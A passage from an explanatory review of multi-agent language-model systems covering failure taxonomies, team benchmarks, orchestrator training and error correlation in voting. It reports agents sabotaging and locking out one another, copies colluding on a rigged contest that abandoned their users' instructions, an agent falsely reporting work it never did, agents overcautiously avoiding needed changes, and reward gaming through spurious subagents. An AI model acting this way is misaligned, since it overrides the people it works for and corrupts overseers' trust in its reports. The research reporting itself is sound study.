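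A better model reduced the number of mistakes, but the framework strongly influenced which kinds remained. With Qwen2.5-Coder, agents didn't recognise when to stop in 94 ChatDev runs, compared with 3 MetaGPT runs, while 47 MetaGPT runs ended too early, compared with 1 ChatDev run. Both frameworks used the same model, so the frameworks must account for nearly all of that difference.

Even the failures that Cemri and colleagues attribute to system design depend partly on the problems the system is given. They report that, with AG2 and GPT-4o kept fixed, design failures per run rose from 0.53 on school arithmetic to 1.19 on olympiad mathematics.

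Cemri and colleagues accept that some failures stem from the limits of the models, but they deliberately looked for patterns that better design, coordination or checking could reduce. That approach suits a tool for engineers, but it means the list can't also measure what share of all failures design is responsible for. They argue against simply waiting for better models because their redesigns raised success without changing the model. They don't claim that redesign is enough, and they think models may need training to infer what their partners need to know in order to address failures between agents.

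Other inventories of failures also show causes in both the model and the organisation. *MASLab* (2025), a common codebase for testing multi-agent methods, includes an analysis of AgentVerse, a framework in which a model first recruits a team by listing its members in a set format. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, formatting mistakes caused 57 per cent of the failures on a set of mathematics problems. The researchers chose this case because it was an outlier, but they saw similar problems in other frameworks. A single agent wouldn't need to list team members, so the organisation made these mistakes possible, but a model better at following formats would make fewer of them.

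*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that keep private information and act for different people. Its list includes failures with no counterpart in Cemri and colleagues' list, such as never discovering what another agent can do. It also omits step repetition, lost history and conversation resets, on the grounds that these require a shared process. Changing how agents are arranged therefore removes some failures and introduces others.

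The collection's largest gap is the lack of single-agent runs on the same tasks. Without them, a failure rate of 75 per cent could mean either that the group is badly organised or that the task is too hard for the model. Two projects from 2026 compared groups with single agents on the same tasks.

### Two programmers on one codebase

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 programming tasks. The researchers, from Stanford University and SAP, wrote new features for real open-source projects, along with tests for each feature. Each task consists of two compatible features that affect the same code. For example, one might change how an image library saves files, while the other adds a backup to the same step.

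Each agent implements one feature and sees only the instructions for that feature. It works on a private copy of the code, can message its partner at any time and may take up to 100 actions. At the end, a program merges the two sets of changes, and a small model resolves trivial conflicts such as differences in indentation. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. In the comparison, one agent writes both features alone.

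Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25 per cent of the time, roughly half the rate of a single agent with the same total workload. Across all five models tested, including three weaker ones, working in pairs reduced success by 30 per cent on average. The gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. A single agent could often do the whole job, so a lack of programming skill can't explain the difference.

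Messaging took up as much as a fifth of the agents' actions. It reduced conflicts between their edits but made no significant difference to success. Khatua and colleagues explain this by separating two problems. To avoid conflicts, the agents need to agree on who edits which lines. Those that sent a plan in their first message had conflicts in 29 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for the others. To make the features work together, they must also agree on what the code will do. In one case the agents divided the lines correctly but never discussed the values their functions should use, and the merged program failed.

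Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed traces and attributed 42 per cent of the failures to wrong expectations, where one agent had explained its plan and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. Another 32 per cent came from broken commitments. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner had relied on the report and had no way to verify it. The other 26 per cent were communication failures, such as leaving a direct question unanswered. These figures have the same weakness as the labels of Cemri and colleagues, because people judged the causes by reading traces. The sample is also smaller, but the drop in success doesn't depend on these judgements.

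In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 with three and 30.0 with four. Part of that fall may be because more features had to work at once, if each extra agent brought an extra feature, as in the main benchmark. If each feature independently succeeded 83 per cent of the time, two would both succeed in 69 per cent of cases, three in 57 and four in 47. The actual results with three and four agents were well below that, so coordination probably got harder too.

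Someone who blames organisation could argue that these agents were poorly organised. Neither agent could see the other's code or test the combined program before submitting it, whereas human programmers merge their work often and run the tests each time. Khatua and colleagues chose these restrictions to measure what the models can do without such support, and they invite others to build better tools. They suspect that the models struggle partly because they are trained to distrust claims they can't check, which is sensible with strangers but makes it harder to work with a partner whose code they can't see.

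Unlike Cemri and colleagues, Khatua and colleagues therefore attribute the failures mainly to the agents' poor grasp of what their partners know and intend. They think strict workflows hide this weakness, and they expect it to last until developers train models for teamwork. In a few successful runs, the agents agreed on a precise division of files or lines without being prompted, which suggests that they can coordinate, but not reliably.

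### One task, four organisations

In Pulse 2.0's *Interview With Jeremy McEntire About The Organizational Physics Of Multi-Agent AI*, McEntire, head of engineering at Wander, describes comparing four ways of organising the same model. Each arrangement had to build the server side of the same application from seven separate services on a budget of $50, and McEntire fixed the scoring rules in advance.

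A single agent completed everything, while a hierarchy, in which a coordinator delegated to workers, completed 64 per cent. A self-organised group, whose agents coordinated through traces left in a shared workspace, completed 32 per cent. The fourth arrangement, a pipeline of 11 stages, spent its entire budget on planning and produced no working code, according to the Vietnamese business site CafeF's *Nghiên cứu mới*.

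Published accounts disagree about the sample size. CafeF reports that the single agent succeeded 28 times out of 28, while Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology News describes 28 different programming tasks. McEntire describes one task. The other percentages correspond to 18 and 9 out of 28, but the 28 could also be items on the scoring sheet for a single project. If so, the experiment may consist of one project per arrangement, and another attempt could have turned out quite differently. It is safer to treat the result as an example than as a measured failure rate.

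The fixed budget also makes the result harder to interpret. Groups spend part of their $50 on messages and planning, so some of the failures may have happened because the budget was too small for a group. A buyer with $50 would still choose the single agent. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of constraint across 260 configurations.

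McEntire's agents had no careers, egos or office politics, yet they ignored one another, repeated finished work and got stuck in planning. He infers that these problems come from the structure of organisations and not from human nature. But he has also said that AI systems reproduce the dysfunctions of organisations because they learned from text that organisations produced. If the second explanation is right, different training might remove the problems, whereas structural problems would remain however the models were trained.

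A much larger experiment suggests that self-organised groups are not always worse. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, ran 25,000 tasks with eight models, groups of 4 to 256 agents and eight ways of coordinating them. Agents that took turns in a fixed order but chose their own roles did 14 per cent better than groups with a central coordinator. Weaker models, however, did better under central direction. This supports the claim that organisation affects results even when the model stays the same. An organisation that suits one generation of models may also work poorly for the next, so it is risky to apply lessons from GPT-4o's failures to newer agents.

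## The case that cooperation is a skill models can be trained in

Developers teach a model to reason by setting it problems and rewarding right answers. Until recently, models mostly worked on those problems alone, without having to tell a partner what they had found, wait for a partner's result or judge whether a partner was mistaken. Some researchers think this is why the early groups failed. If so, the dropped roles and missing messages come from inexperience, and practice should reduce them. Khatua and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their pairs of programming agents.

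### Models that learned to think alone

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI wrote that they expect training to replace prompts that fix each agent's role or the number of agents. They compared these prompts to "let's think step by step", a phrase users added to questions to get better answers from models such as GPT-4. Users no longer needed the phrase after developers trained models to reason. With enough practice, a model could also learn how many subagents to start, which Anthropic's engineers had to spell out in their research system's prompt.

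Ho and Denain expect this change for two reasons. AI companies already spend heavily on trial-and-error training and can devote part of that training to agents that work together. Also, a prompt written in advance covers only the situations its writer foresaw, while an agent partway through a task can see what the task requires. They thought AI companies might announce models trained to coordinate within a year or two, and Moonshot published its trained orchestrator less than six months later.

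Ho and Denain also acknowledge that groups use more computing power, so customers may prefer a cheaper answer that is slightly worse. They add that large gains require tasks that split into parts with little shared context. They believe most economically valuable work can be split this way, but call the actual share an open problem.

Noam Brown, who leads OpenAI's public discussion of the subject, worked on programs that play poker and the negotiation game Diplomacy before joining the company in 2023. In a June 2025 interview on the Latent Space podcast, titled *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he compared the AI systems of the day to cavemen. According to Understanding AI, he meant that they lacked cooperation and civilisation. He also thought researchers had relied on methods that needed too much human guidance and wouldn't improve naturally with more computing power.

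By September 2026 Brown was describing a different approach, in which OpenAI sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message one another and encourages them to achieve objectives together. He called this "a very difficult thing to train". Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. They seemed to prefer working by themselves.

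Understanding AI attributes the teamwork of the OpenAI agents that attacked another company in July 2026 to this training. But Brown has not explained how OpenAI overcame the difficulty, and he mainly credits more general and more powerful models. He also credited the model for the work that 10,000 agents did on the equations of fluid motion, saying he wouldn't give even 10 per cent of the credit to the use of many agents. A group of agents can therefore succeed at a hard task without being especially good at cooperation.

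### How Moonshot trained an orchestrator

Moonshot has published more about its method. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5*, describes a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program gives a model many tasks, scores the results and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Training a group is harder than training one agent. Suppose an orchestrator sends out five subagents, four return correct facts, the fifth returns a false one, and the final answer is wrong. Giving all five a low score would discourage the four that did well. If the final answer happened to be right anyway, a high score for all five would reward the one that made a mistake. If all the agents are learning at once, each also has to adapt to partners whose behaviour keeps changing.

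Moonshot avoided both problems by training only the orchestrator. The subagents ran an earlier version of the model that stayed the same throughout training. The orchestrator received their reports as it would the results of a web search, and it learned which assignments tended to produce useful reports. To save computing power, Moonshot started with small subagents and moved to larger ones later.

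The orchestrator's reward had three parts:

r = w₁ · r_parallel + w₂ · r_finish + r_perf.

The last part, r_perf, measures how well the group did the task. The other two reward the orchestrator for starting subagents (r_parallel) and for having them finish their assignments (r_finish). The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much these two rewards count.

An example with invented numbers shows why the extra parts of the reward are useful. Early in training, an orchestrator might solve 50 per cent of tasks alone but only 40 per cent when it delegates, because it writes poor assignments. If the reward depends only on solving the task, the orchestrator will learn to work alone and never get the practice it needs to delegate well, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. With a reward of 1 for each solved task and a bonus of 0.2 for starting subagents, the average reward is 0.6 for delegating and 0.5 for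 working alone, so the orchestrator keeps delegating.

However, the orchestrator could also collect that bonus by starting dozens of subagents with nothing sensible to do, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The reward for finished assignments discourages this, because subagents with impossible or meaningless assignments are less likely to finish. But an orchestrator could still hand out trivial assignments that always get finished, so Moonshot gradually reduced the weights on both the bonus and this reward to zero. By the end of training, the orchestrator was rewarded only for the quality of the result.

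Moonshot also limited how long a run could take, using a measure it calls critical steps. It divides each run into stages. In each stage t the orchestrator acts, and it may start a batch of subagents that work at the same time. The stage lasts until the slowest of them is done, so the length of the run is

critical steps = Σₜ (S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t)),

where S_main(t) is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t and S_sub,i(t) is the number taken by subagent i.

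Suppose a task requires reading 60 documents, at one step each. If the orchestrator spends one step assigning ten documents to each of six subagents and one step writing the answer, the run takes 1 + 10 + 1 = 12 critical steps. If it gives 50 documents to one subagent and two to each of the others, the run takes 52. Under a limit of 30, only the even split finishes in time. Starting six more subagents to reread the same documents leaves the count at 12, so the extra copies don't make the run faster.

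The six extra subagents double the reading and the cost of computing, but they bring no penalty because the number of critical steps stays the same. The measure therefore trains an orchestrator to save time, and it penalises wasted computing only when that makes the run longer.

The training tasks also encouraged delegation. Many required searching a large number of independent sources, reading long documents or downloading many files, and a single agent could hardly finish them within the limits. The prompts never told the orchestrator to use subagents. During training, its accuracy and the number of subagents working at once rose steadily.

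Moonshot then compared the swarm with a single Kimi K2.5 agent on three sets of tasks. BrowseComp consists of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. WideSearch tasks require an agent to collect long lists of facts, and the score combines the share of the correct items that the agent finds with the share of its listed items that are correct. Moonshot wrote the third set itself.

| | Single agent | Swarm |
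|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own tasks | 41.6% | 58.3% |

On WideSearch, the swarm also reached a given score three to four and a half times faster. But Moonshot designed its own tasks to suit parallel work, and the large gain on BrowseComp depends on which single agent the swarm is compared with. *Kimi K2.5* also reports a BrowseComp score of 74.9 per cent for a single agent that clears out old material when its context fills up. The swarm beat that agent by only 3.5 percentage points, so much of its advantage probably came from keeping each context small, which a single agent can also do to some extent.

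These figures also don't isolate the effect of training. To isolate it, Moonshot would have to compare the trained orchestrator with an untrained one that had the same subagents. The rising accuracy during training is the closest evidence, but it comes from the tasks the orchestrator was trained on.

*SwarmBench* tested Kimi K2.5 alongside other companies' models as orchestrators. Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time with slightly fewer. The time saved depended on whether the orchestrator avoided repeated work and unnecessary waiting. Kimi K2.5's training may therefore have taught it to delegate often without making it unusually good at delegating.

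A second published method starts with examples. In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026), researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters to direct three models with 20 to 30 billion each. The small model first learned to imitate 4,470 successful runs, chosen partly because they showed recovery from a failed tool. It then practised by reinforcement learning on 3,742 mathematics problems. The researchers left out problems that a larger model always or never solved in eight attempts, because when every attempt gets the same score, there is no basis for encouraging one behaviour over another.

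Both methods train one agent to direct others, and the subagents don't learn to work with one another. Directing others may be the easier part of cooperation. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents already work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with clear requests and replies. They struggle when the others are long-lived peers with their own goals and there is no clear hierarchy.

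### Eighty agents build a game

Anthropic tested such peers by asking swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Every agent in a swarm ran the same Claude model. Each had its own virtual computer, and they shared a forum and a code repository. The swarms worked for 12 hours.

The researchers compared five models on two measures. The first was the share of proposed changes that had been merged into the main version of the game by the end. A change that conflicts with someone else's can't be merged until somebody resolves the conflict. The second was code sharing, which is the proportion of a file that other agents wrote, averaged over the files an agent worked on and weighted by the agent's own share of each file. An agent that wrote 90 per cent of one file and 10 per cent of another scores 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, while an agent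 that wrote half of each scores 0.5.

Agents running the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, edited the same files but often abandoned their changes when these conflicted. In swarms of 80, the Sonnet agents proposed 876 changes and the Opus agents proposed 980, and both groups left most of them unfinished. The share of changes they merged fell steeply as the swarms grew.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because the agents hardly worked together. The typical agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files, so its changes had little to conflict with. Only Sonnet 5 merged at a high rate while sharing a relatively large amount of code, though that amount was still low in absolute terms.

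Agents that keep to their own files aren't necessarily failing to cooperate, since human programmers also divide projects to stay out of each other's way. But the files still have to work together, and CooperBench showed that pairs of agents can avoid conflicting edits and still produce parts that don't fit. Neither of Anthropic's measures captures whether the parts fit. The games were bad with every model, with confusing controls and speeds that didn't suit human players.

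The researchers also varied how the swarms were organised. Some were told only to form teams, some were given a list of teams to form, and some had one agent as chief executive. Anthropic reports that these prompts made little difference, whereas the choice of model changed how agents worked together. This supports the view that cooperation depends on what a model has learned. It doesn't show that training in cooperation caused the improvement, because Anthropic doesn't explain how the five models' training differed, and newer models are usually better at programming too.

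However, general ability doesn't seem to fully explain how well models cooperate. Sonnet 5 shared more code than Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic considers the Mythos models more capable. The researchers conclude that coordination doesn't arise from greater intelligence or from training each agent individually to behave well.

### Three copies with incompatible instructions

In the game experiment, all the agents had the same goal. Anthropic also tested copies with conflicting instructions. It gave three copies of one model access to the same program and asked each to rewrite it in a different programming language. Each copy started without any information about the others. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the test 120 times with each model.

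With every model, the agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to undo one another's work and protect their own. In some runs, one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out. In others, all but one gave up. A run counted as a truce if all three agreed on how to settle the matter, which could mean standing down and asking a human to decide.

With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. With 120 runs per model, the difference is too large to be due to chance. Anthropic attributes it partly to whether a model considers what the others might be trying to do. Agents that reached a truce had recognised that the others were following conflicting instructions and were not hostile. Some apologised and removed the obstacles they had put in place.

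The 98 per cent figure describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force before the agents reversed this and agreed on a truce. Someone whose work had been locked out for an hour might not regard that as cooperation. The researchers warn that more capable models can also use force more quickly.

A truce among the agents may not serve the people who gave the instructions. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a contest and keep whichever version of the program ran fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win. The losers accepted the result and abandoned what their users had asked for. Three human contractors in the same position would probably have called the client. The contest ended the conflict, but the agents made a decision that belonged to their users.

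### How much better scaffolding can do

Without waiting for better-trained models, developers can improve the scaffolding, meaning the prompts, tools and rules around the agents. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes two attempts at this by Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools.

Cursor's first large swarm built a web browser from scratch in early 2026. Lin considers it a successful proof of concept that fell far short of polished software. Cursor then redesigned the scaffolding and tested it by having agents write their own version of SQLite, a widely used database program, in Rust. The agents worked from the 835-page manual, without SQLite's code, its tests or internet access. Cursor graded the results with millions of database queries with known correct answers, and it didn't tell the agents that these tests existed.

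The old and new swarms used the same models, and each had four hours. The new swarm scored higher with each of four combinations of models. Its scores ranged from 73 to 85 per cent, while the old swarm's ranged from 11 to 77. The contrast was clearest when Grok 4.5 did all the work.

| Grok 4.5 | Old scaffolding | New scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| Queries answered correctly | Cursor paused the run before the second hour ended | 80% after four hours |
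| Conflicting changes | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate packages of code | 54, including three for the same query language | 9 |

Both swarms divide their agents into planners, which split up the goal, and workers, which write the code. In the old swarm, two planners might unknowingly design the same component in different ways. The new instructions require planners to make the design decisions themselves and to check that no question is decided in two branches of the work. Planners record their decisions in shared documents. If two documents contradict each other, another agent reconciles them, and links in the code show which parts must change.

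Workers in Cursor's system used to handle conflicts badly, either overwriting the other agent's change or abandoning their own. Now a neutral agent merges the changes. When too many agents add code to one file, a worker can flag it, the system blocks further changes, and another agent splits the file. Cursor also added several kinds of reviewer, some that see a worker's whole record and some that see only the resulting code.

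These results show that organisation can make a large difference even when the models stay the same. Anthropic found that roles and hierarchy hardly mattered, but it changed only what the prompt said about teams. Cursor also changed the software that all the work passed through, so the software could block further edits to a file whether or not the agents had learned to leave it alone.

The experiment has weaknesses. Lin appears to describe one run of each kind, and Cursor changed many things at once, so it isn't clear which changes helped. The task also suited a swarm unusually well. The manual specified in great detail what the program should do, while Anthropic's agents had to invent a game. SQLite's code is public, so the models had probably seen much of it in training even though they couldn't look it up.

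Some of the failures also came from what the models had learned. Agents were reluctant to change the core of the program even when necessary. Lin thinks they had picked up this caution from working on existing code with humans watching. Cursor had to give them explicit permission to make such changes and a procedure for explaining them to other agents. It also had to drop GPT-5.6 Sol from the comparison because that model took emphatic wording in the prompts so literally that its swarms became uncontrollable. Scaffolding that works for one model can therefore fail with another, even a newer one. Lin also suggests training models to write better notes for later agents, so Cursor sees a role for both scaffolding and training.

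### Bureaucracy in Minecraft

In a game world, a swarm can't rely on a manual or a system for merging code. In autumn 2026, researchers at the start-up investor Y Combinator and Olam Labs put 50 agents running GPT-6.1 Sol into the building game Minecraft and gave them three hours to create a thriving civilisation. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports that the agents never did. Zombies killed many of them on the first night, and although dying had few consequences, the agents dropped many of their ambitious plans.

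The survivors became cautious and spent much of their time on administration. Four agents took 11 minutes to appoint a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal and one block of wheat. A single agent could have used the bone meal immediately. The agents could communicate and assign a role, but they did both for a job too small to need either. The researchers said they had seen similar behaviour in groups of programming agents.

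This is some evidence against the view that training solves the problem, since the agents ran a recent model from the company that Brown says trains its models to work together. But it isn't clear whether GPT-6.1 Sol received that training, or whether practice on other tasks should carry over to Minecraft. An agent rewarded for coordinating might also learn to coordinate too much. Moonshot rewarded its orchestrator for starting subagents, but phased the reward out because of a similar risk.

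The same researchers also had teams of ten GPT-6.1 Sol agents and ten Claude Opus 5.5 agents play against each other. When a faulty tool stopped players from breaking blocks, the GPT agents worked out the cause and told one another how to get round it, while several of the Claude agents concluded that breaking blocks was impossible. In another game, the GPT teams won six of seven matches. The models evidently cooperated in different ways, as one would expect if training shapes these habits. But the GPT teams may also have been better at the games, and the way they shared the workaround shows that the model behind the fertiliser committee could cooperate well when something urgent came up.

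An earlier Minecraft experiment relied much more on scaffolding. *Project Sid* (2024) placed between 10 and more than 1,000 agents in simulated societies, where they reportedly developed specialised roles without being assigned them. The agents ran on an architecture built to keep their speech and actions consistent. According to Science Focus' *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village*, the developers also had to add mechanisms to break harmful cycles and stop the society from collapsing. When members of the public asked the agents for help, some agents left to pursue their own plans.

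### Companies that test their own systems

Most of the evidence that models can be trained to cooperate comes from companies with a commercial interest in the results, and these companies choose which tasks, comparisons and runs to report. This is a serious objection, but it applies to some of the evidence more than the rest.

OpenAI's account is the hardest to check because it consists largely of Brown's interviews. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* does not claim that OpenAI has published a training objective for the parallel agents in Codex, its programming tool. Moonshot has explained its reward and released the trained model, so outsiders can test what the model does, as SwarmBench did. But they can't repeat the training. The survey calls Kimi K2.5 the most openly documented industrial example it found, but notes that the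 full details of the data, optimiser and comparison experiments aren't reproducible.

Cursor has released the code from one of its new swarms. That run used Opus 4.8 throughout and wasn't part of the comparison between the old and new scaffolding, so outsiders can inspect the code but can't use it to judge how much the redesign helped. Lin says the code looks great at first glance and that Cursor hasn't analysed it in depth.

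One reason to believe Anthropic's results is that many are unflattering, such as its agents making unplayable games and sabotaging one another. But Mythos 5 did very well in the test with conflicting instructions, and Anthropic both designed that test and classified the outcomes.

Independent testing alone wouldn't settle whether training in cooperation works, because the models outsiders can compare, such as Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.6, differ in many ways besides any practice they had with partners. A developer would need to train two versions of one model with equal computing power, one alone and one with other agents, and test both on the same unfamiliar tasks with the same scaffolding. CooperBench would be a natural place to start, since it already compares pairs with single agents. If the version trained with others did better in pairs but no better alone, the improvement would be in cooperation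 rather than programming.

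## Whether the errors of copies cancel or coincide

Copies that cooperate perfectly can still all be wrong. A vote corrects a mistake only if most voters don't share it. Copies of one model share their weights, so only their contexts and the randomness of sampling can make them answer differently. If they all start from the same prompt, only sampling can. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and a program draws one at random using those probabilities. An early draw can lead one copy to reason differently from the rest.

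### Slips and misconceptions

Suppose a model gets a long multiplication right nine times out of ten and otherwise drops a digit. Different copies drop different digits, so a vote removes nearly all of these errors. Now suppose the model has learned a popular misconception about history and gives the wrong date eight times out of ten. A vote among 21 copies will return the wrong date almost every time, and the large majority will make that answer look well supported.

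Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, puts both cases into one formula. Each question has its own probability q that a copy answers it correctly. On any one question the copies' errors are independent, because only the random draws differ. Across a whole set of questions they are correlated, because one copy's failure suggests that the question is hard for the others too. If μ is the average of q over all the questions, the correlation between two copies is

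ρ = Var(q) / (μ(1 − μ)),

where Var(q) measures how much q varies from question to question. If every copy has a 70 per cent chance on every question, ρ is 0 and voting works as Condorcet described. If the copies are always right on 70 per cent of the questions and always wrong on the rest, ρ is 1 and voting changes nothing. A single copy scores 70 per cent either way, so its score can't tell a developer whether voting will help.

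Two answers to each question give much more information than one. For tasks with two possible answers, Liu proves that a majority vote of three is guaranteed to be more accurate than a single answer if pairs with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with none.

### How many voters a group is worth

Statisticians express correlation as an effective number of voters, which is the number of independent voters whose average would be equally steady. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives it in a few lines. If one vote has variance v, the average of n independent votes has variance v/n. If every pair of votes has correlation ρ, the variance is v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Setting this equal to v divided by the effective number gives

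effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Copies | Effective number if ρ = 0.01 | If ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred copies count as about two. However many copies join, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ.

The effective number describes how steady the vote is, but it doesn't determine how often the majority is right (*The Phases of Hierarchy*, 2026). Suppose a single copy scores 70 per cent on each of two quizzes, one in geography and one in chemistry, with two options per question. On half the geography questions, all copies give the same answer, which is right 70 per cent of the time. On the other half, each copy independently has a 70 per cent chance of being right. In the chemistry quiz, each copy has a 90 per cent chance of being right on six questions in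 ten and a 40 per cent chance on the other four, where a misconception makes the wrong answer more likely.

| Copies voting | Geography quiz (ρ = 0.50) | Chemistry quiz (ρ = 0.29) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 5 | 76.8% | 72.2% |
| 11 | 81.1% | 69.8% |
| 21 | 83.7% | 67.0% |
| Limit | 85% | 60% |

In geography, a very large group gets all of the independent half right and 70 per cent of the other half, so no number of copies can score above 85 per cent. In chemistry, a very large group gets only the easy questions right, which are six in ten. Its score of 60 per cent is worse than one copy's, even though the copies' errors are less correlated than in geography. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) approximates a correlated group by its effective number of independent voters. That method would predict limits of about 73 per cent for geography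 and 79 per cent for chemistry, wrongly placing chemistry higher. A developer therefore needs to know the share of questions that a copy is more likely than not to get wrong, as well as how correlated the copies' errors are.

### Sixty-four answers from one model

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each question at least 64 times. Bahuguna used 47 of the questions to form predictions and confirmed them on the other 151.

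Voting lowered Qwen's accuracy on 56.6 per cent of the questions and Llama's on 65.7 per cent. Yet average accuracy rose slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 per cent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 per cent for Llama, because the gains were rarer but often larger. The share of questions harmed overstates the harm, since a fall from 5 per cent to zero counts as much as a fall of 47 points. But it shows that the typical hard question for these models involves a shared misconception, whereas most errors on the simple steps of the Towers of Hanoi were slips.

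Agreement among the copies was a poor guide to whether their most common answer was right. On the questions where Qwen's copies agreed most, that answer was right only 52.5 per cent of the time. The figure for Llama was 28.6 per cent, lower than on the questions where its copies agreed least.

Bahuguna also checked whether a copy's confidence could identify the better votes. Comparing copies on the same question, Bahuguna found no clear difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. Even when a Qwen copy disagreed with the leading answer, it typically gave its own choice odds of more than 700 million to one over the next option. By the time a copy writes down its answer, its reasoning has usually determined what that answer will be, right or wrong. All these results come from small models that do no extended reasoning, so stronger models may have fewer misconceptions on the same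 questions.

Different instructions might make the copies' errors less alike. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) tested this with eight copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, on 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. When every copy had the same standard prompt, the group solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs, with a range of 34 to 42. In other runs, some copies were told to begin with small cases, work backwards from the answer or classify the problem first. The group solved 38 problems with an equal mix of four prompts and 40 with each of two milder mixes. These results all fall within the range for the standard prompt, so none is clearly different from its average.

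Nitarach concludes that random sampling already makes the copies' errors independent, but the calculation can't support this. It leaves out every problem that all the copies got right or all got wrong, and on the rest the formula always gives −1/(n − 1) for n copies, whatever their answers. Other figures from the competition suggest that shared errors remained. At least one of 20 attempts by the same model was right on about 45 or 46 of the problems, so on several of them the model could produce the right answer but a wrong one won the vote.

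### Different models, similar mistakes

Having models from several companies vote together, as Patel and colleagues did, helps only if the models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much models' mistakes differ, using existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. One had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other had 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. They left out the other questions because two good models agree on most questions by being right.

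| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (349 models) | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm (71 models) | 60% | 33.3% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models from the same developer agreed about 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same basic architecture about 8 points more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even across different companies and architectures. A vote among better models may therefore have fewer errors to correct, but a larger share of those errors may be common to all the voters.

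However, picking wrong answers at random is a low baseline. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so two strangers would also agree on wrong answers more often than chance. Errors in the answer key would have a similar effect, because good models would agree on the true answer and both be marked wrong. The comparison is also between different models, not copies, but copies have even more in common, so there is little reason to expect their mistakes to differ more.

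In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) converted such correlations into an effective number of voters. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the nine models counted as 2.18 independent voters, and adding more models like them could never raise the number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair.

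The panel scored 72.0 per cent and its best member, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8. On two similar sets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Part of the correlation between the models' errors may come from the scoring, which treated the majority view of 100 people as correct. Kohli chose a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

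### When every copy has the same good idea

Similarity can also harm a group when no agent has made a mistake. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch of the code called "mvp-game-loop". The name is sensible for a first working version of a game, but it doesn't distinguish one branch from another when 18 agents choose it. When the researchers asked another swarm to have each agent create something impressive, over half of the agents chose either a ray tracer, a program that draws realistic light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could message one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

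The value of a choice in these cases depends on how many other copies make it. Suppose ten copies are looking for a document that is equally likely to be in any of ten folders. If they all reason their way to the same folder, they search only that one. If each picks at random, they search between six and seven different folders on average. If someone assigns each copy a different folder, they search all ten. A vote couldn't help in any of the three searches, because no copy makes a bad choice for it to correct.

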